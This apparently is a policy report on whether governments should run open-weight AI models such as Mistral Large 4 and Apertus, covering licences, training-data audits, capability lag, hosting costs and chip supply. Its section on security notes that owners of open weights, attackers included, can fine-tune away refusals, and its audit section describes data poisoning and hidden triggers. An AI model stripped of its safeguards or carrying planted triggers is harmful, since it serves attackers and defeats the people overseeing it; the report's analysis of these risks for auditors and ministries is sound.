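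Once thousands of people have downloaded a file, neither its publisher nor any government can delete all the copies. The French and Belgian ministries could therefore keep running Large 4 if Mistral closed. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the weights come under Mistral's own licence rather than a standard open-source one, so a ministry's lawyers should read the licence before its engineers build anything. If a ministry broke the licence, Mistral could sue but could not switch the model off.

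Publication also makes the gap in the French announcements less important, because AMIAD can download Large 4 and fine-tune it within the licence, whatever the framework agreement allows. This does not give AMIAD access to Mistral's engineers or closed models.

Mistral's strongest argument for open weights is that security teams can remove guardrails that obstruct their work. A team defending a network needs to reproduce an attack before it can block it, but a closed model may refuse to help because the request resembles an attacker's. If the team has its own copy of Large 4, it can train the model not to refuse such requests.

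An attacker can do the same. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses almost 97% of malicious requests about cybersecurity, more than any other open model it measured, but that figure applies to the model as Mistral released it. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that another open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack. Once a ministry and its adversaries have copies of an open model, the supplier cannot take it back from either.

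### How the Swiss made Apertus

The two Swiss federal institutes of technology, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The larger is the same size as the Llama model that the US Army used in CamoGPT.

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes a model trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, using up to 4,096 AI chips at once. About 40% of the text was in languages other than English. The developers also trained the model to hold conversations, using examples in 149 languages, and wrote some of that material specifically for Romansh, which few commercial suppliers have reason to support.

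Many websites publish a file called robots.txt that lists the pages automated programs should not visit. The Swiss team applied the robots.txt files from January 2025 to pages that other people had collected years earlier. If a newspaper had blocked AI companies in 2024, for example, the team removed its articles even from a 2019 collection. The team also removed personal information and toxic text. It filtered the data this way to meet the rules of the EU AI Act and similar laws, which left less text to train the model on.

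The team also changed the training method to stop the model from reciting its sources. Normally a model learns to predict every token in a passage, and if it sees the passage often enough, it can reproduce it word for word. Apertus was trained with a method called the Goldfish objective, which doesn't score the model's predictions for some of the tokens. The model never learns what comes at those points, so when it starts to reproduce the passage, it has to guess and soon diverges from the original. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that this worked even for text that the model had seen 128 times.

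A public body could try the same method when it fine-tunes a model on its own files. The method might make a benefits office's model less likely to repeat a claimant's medical history to a stranger. But the Swiss results come from the main training run on web text, so the office would have to test the method on its own model. The method also would not stop the model from revealing a fact in different words.

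### What training records let an auditor do

Most companies that release weights don't publish their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The Swiss team published its data-preparation scripts, training code, tests and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

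An agency that suspects Apertus had already seen the questions in a public exam can rebuild the training data and search for them. At roughly four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens take up 60 terabytes:

time to search = 60,000 GB / 1 GB per second = 60,000 seconds ≈ 17 hours

That is an overnight job for one machine with fast disks.

An auditor can look for hidden triggers in the same way. The Swiss researchers included some artificial text in the training data to study memorisation and data poisoning, which means planting examples to change a model's behaviour. They published that text as a separate dataset, so anyone can look up what they planted and test how it affected the model. Someone with only the weights would probably never know the text was there.

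If the finished model gives worse answers about one group of people, an auditor can put the same questions to each intermediate checkpoint (a copy saved during training), find out roughly when the fault appeared and look at the data the team was using at that point. An auditor can't do this with Large 4's weights alone, because they come only from the end of training.

A search of the training records can find an exact question or a strange phrase, but many faults come from millions of ordinary sentences that share the same slight bias. An auditor could read a thousand of them without seeing anything wrong. The benefits office would still have to run its 500 test claims on Apertus.

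An agency also needs people who can do this work. It can find outside experts more easily for Apertus than for a closed model, because any university can examine Apertus without signing a secrecy agreement, and other researchers can check its findings. By contrast, the Houston teachers' expert could see the scoring code only under a protective order.

Apertus also gives a government the most freedom to make changes, because its licence is permissive and engineers can continue training from an earlier checkpoint instead of the finished model. A canton could train a late checkpoint on its own laws and administrative language, then repeat the published conversation training. This costs more than ordinary fine-tuning but may work better for a language or subject that the original data barely covered.

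### How far behind the open models are

A government that insists on weights it can keep has to accept a weaker model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

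Other measurements give a wider range:

| Date | Ability tested | Open-weight model | Behind closed models by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | General | The best available, averaged since January | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |

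The May and October figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute. Barry explains the October figure in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The July figure is from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which put the gap at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The numbers differ partly because the researchers tested different skills. A model can write and reason almost as well as the leading models and still be much worse at breaking into a network. The gap may also have narrowed since Epoch AI published its cybersecurity figure on 16 October, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was not yet available to anyone then.

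The lag also grows after a model is released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. If a ministry had needed six months to approve it, the model would have been about eight months behind when it was first used. Approving a model faster could therefore help the ministry more than choosing a slightly better one.

All these lags probably understate the gap on private work, because companies can tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on those with secret questions. A ministry's own files are more like the secret tests. Raschka also counted only models on sale to the public, so closed models may be further ahead than outsiders can measure.

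Mistral Large 4 scores considerably lower than the best open models. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave the preview version 38 points in early October, which put it behind models from four Chinese companies, according to Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 later that month and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

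On 27 October Artificial Analysis revised its index so that 60% of the tests had secret questions or answers. Large 4 fell from 38 to 25 points while Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026). Le Fil IA is an automated news service, so the exact figures need some caution, but the pattern fits the comparison of public and secret benchmarks.

These scores describe the preview. Mistral trained the model for three more weeks before releasing the weights, and its score on a test of command-line work rose from 28% to 41%. The released model roughly tied with GLM-5.3, the leading open model, on an index of programming ability. In a blind comparison, people still preferred Opus 5.5's code 78% of the time. Mistral chose which tests to publish. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reasonably calls the model "mid-pack".

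Apertus is much weaker. Hernández-Cano and colleagues claimed only that it led the fully open models of 2025 and did well for its size in many languages. It has about a fifteenth as many weights as Large 4. It also cannot process images, so a benefits office would need another program to turn scanned letters into text before Apertus could summarise them. It can take in about 65,000 tokens at a time, enough for a typical claim of 26,000 tokens.

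As with the Pentagon's installed copy of Claude, a model's lag matters much more for defending a network than for summarising letters. A ministry that refuses Chinese models, perhaps because of findings like CAISI's about DeepSeek, gives up about three months of progress by choosing the best American open model instead, and more by choosing a European one.

### Fitting a trillion weights on a server

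Large 4 has about a trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them for each token. Most of the weights are divided into 128 groups, called experts, and a small part of the model picks four experts for each token. One further group is used for every token. This makes the model much faster than its size suggests, but the machine still has to hold all the groups in memory because the next token may need any of them.

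A common type of AI server has eight chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each. If each weight takes up one byte:

weights = 1,000 billion × 1 byte = 1,000 GB

memory in the server = 8 × 141 GB = 1,128 GB

left for the work itself = 128 GB

The remaining 128 gigabytes hold the intermediate results for the documents the model is processing. At an illustrative 0.1 megabytes per token, the server could hold about 1.28 million tokens, or 49 benefit claims at once. Maier puts Large 4's exact size at 1.05 trillion weights, which would leave 78 gigabytes, enough for 30 claims.

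At two bytes per weight, the weights would need 2,000 gigabytes, too much for one such server. At half a byte they would need about 500, leaving far more room, but storing weights at such low precision can make the answers worse. An office that uses the compressed version should run its test claims on that version, because the published scores may not apply to it. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would need three servers even at one byte per weight. Apertus needs 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which leaves most of a server free.

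The people cost more than the machines. Suppose a server costs $400,000 and lasts four years, and a ministry buys two so that one can fail. Suppose also that electricity costs $35,000 a year and that four engineers, who share the work of keeping the service running and secure, cost $200,000 each. These are round numbers for illustration rather than quotations:

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Two servers | $200,000 |
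| Electricity | $35,000 |
| Four engineers | $800,000 |
| Total | $1,035,000 |

Mistral also sells Large 4 through its API, at $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens. At those prices, processing the benefits office's 900 daily claims would cost about $18 a day, or $4,500 a year. The office would pay more than 200 times as much to run the model itself. If 100 such offices shared the two servers, each would still pay more than twice the API price.

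The price difference is a good argument for a shared government service rather than a separate one in every office, but a defence ministry may not be allowed to send its files to an API at any price. For civilian work, a government could use the cheap API every day and keep one server with the same weights in reserve, so that it could switch to its own copy without rewriting its prompts if the API disappeared. This backup is possible only if the supplier publishes the weights, and it may be the most practical benefit of an open model for an ordinary agency.

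A ministry that wants to run several models at once, or give one to hundreds of thousands of users, needs far more than two servers. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) called the cost of running the preview its biggest flaw. Mistral has since reduced the model's token use, and reports that the model uses 47% fewer tokens than GLM-5.3 for a typical programming task.

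### Paying for the next model, and for the chips

A state that keeps its model forever will eventually have an old one. Mistral trained Large 4 for about two months on roughly 4,000 chips:

4,000 chips × 60 days × 24 hours = 5.76 million chip-hours

At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, that comes to about $17 million, which many governments could afford. But this figure understates the full cost because it covers only the final run. Mistral's science team has grown to about 300 people. If each costs $300,000 a year, the team costs $90 million a year, and failed experiments add to that.

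The Swiss could avoid some of these costs because they had a public supercomputer and many university researchers. But those researchers also have to teach and write papers, and a grant or a computing allocation can end. A ministry that builds a service on Apertus should find out who will pay for a better version in three years, just as it should if it builds on a company's model.

Keeping up also gets more expensive. The AI computing capacity that the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. To keep the same share of it, a programme with 4,000 chips today would need 10,000 similar ones next year and 25,000 the year after. More efficient training methods can offset part of this, but the leading companies will use them too.

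Neither France nor Switzerland makes the AI chips these models need. Mistral used Nvidia's, and the usual alternative, AMD, is also American. The French manufacturer Bull chose AMD's AI chips for a €388 million supercomputer contract in Finland (Rahmoune, 2026, *Supercalculateurs : le géant français Bull décroche un contrat à 400 millions d'euros*). Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022. An American ban on chip exports to Europe seems unlikely, but the order that cut off allied governments from Anthropic's newest models had also seemed unlikely.

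Under such a ban, France and Switzerland could keep running the models they already have, because chips last for years and a ministry could replace failed ones with chips from less important work. They would lose the ability to train competitive successors much sooner than the ability to run their current models. They could still use their existing machines to adapt those models to new laws, vocabulary and kinds of document.
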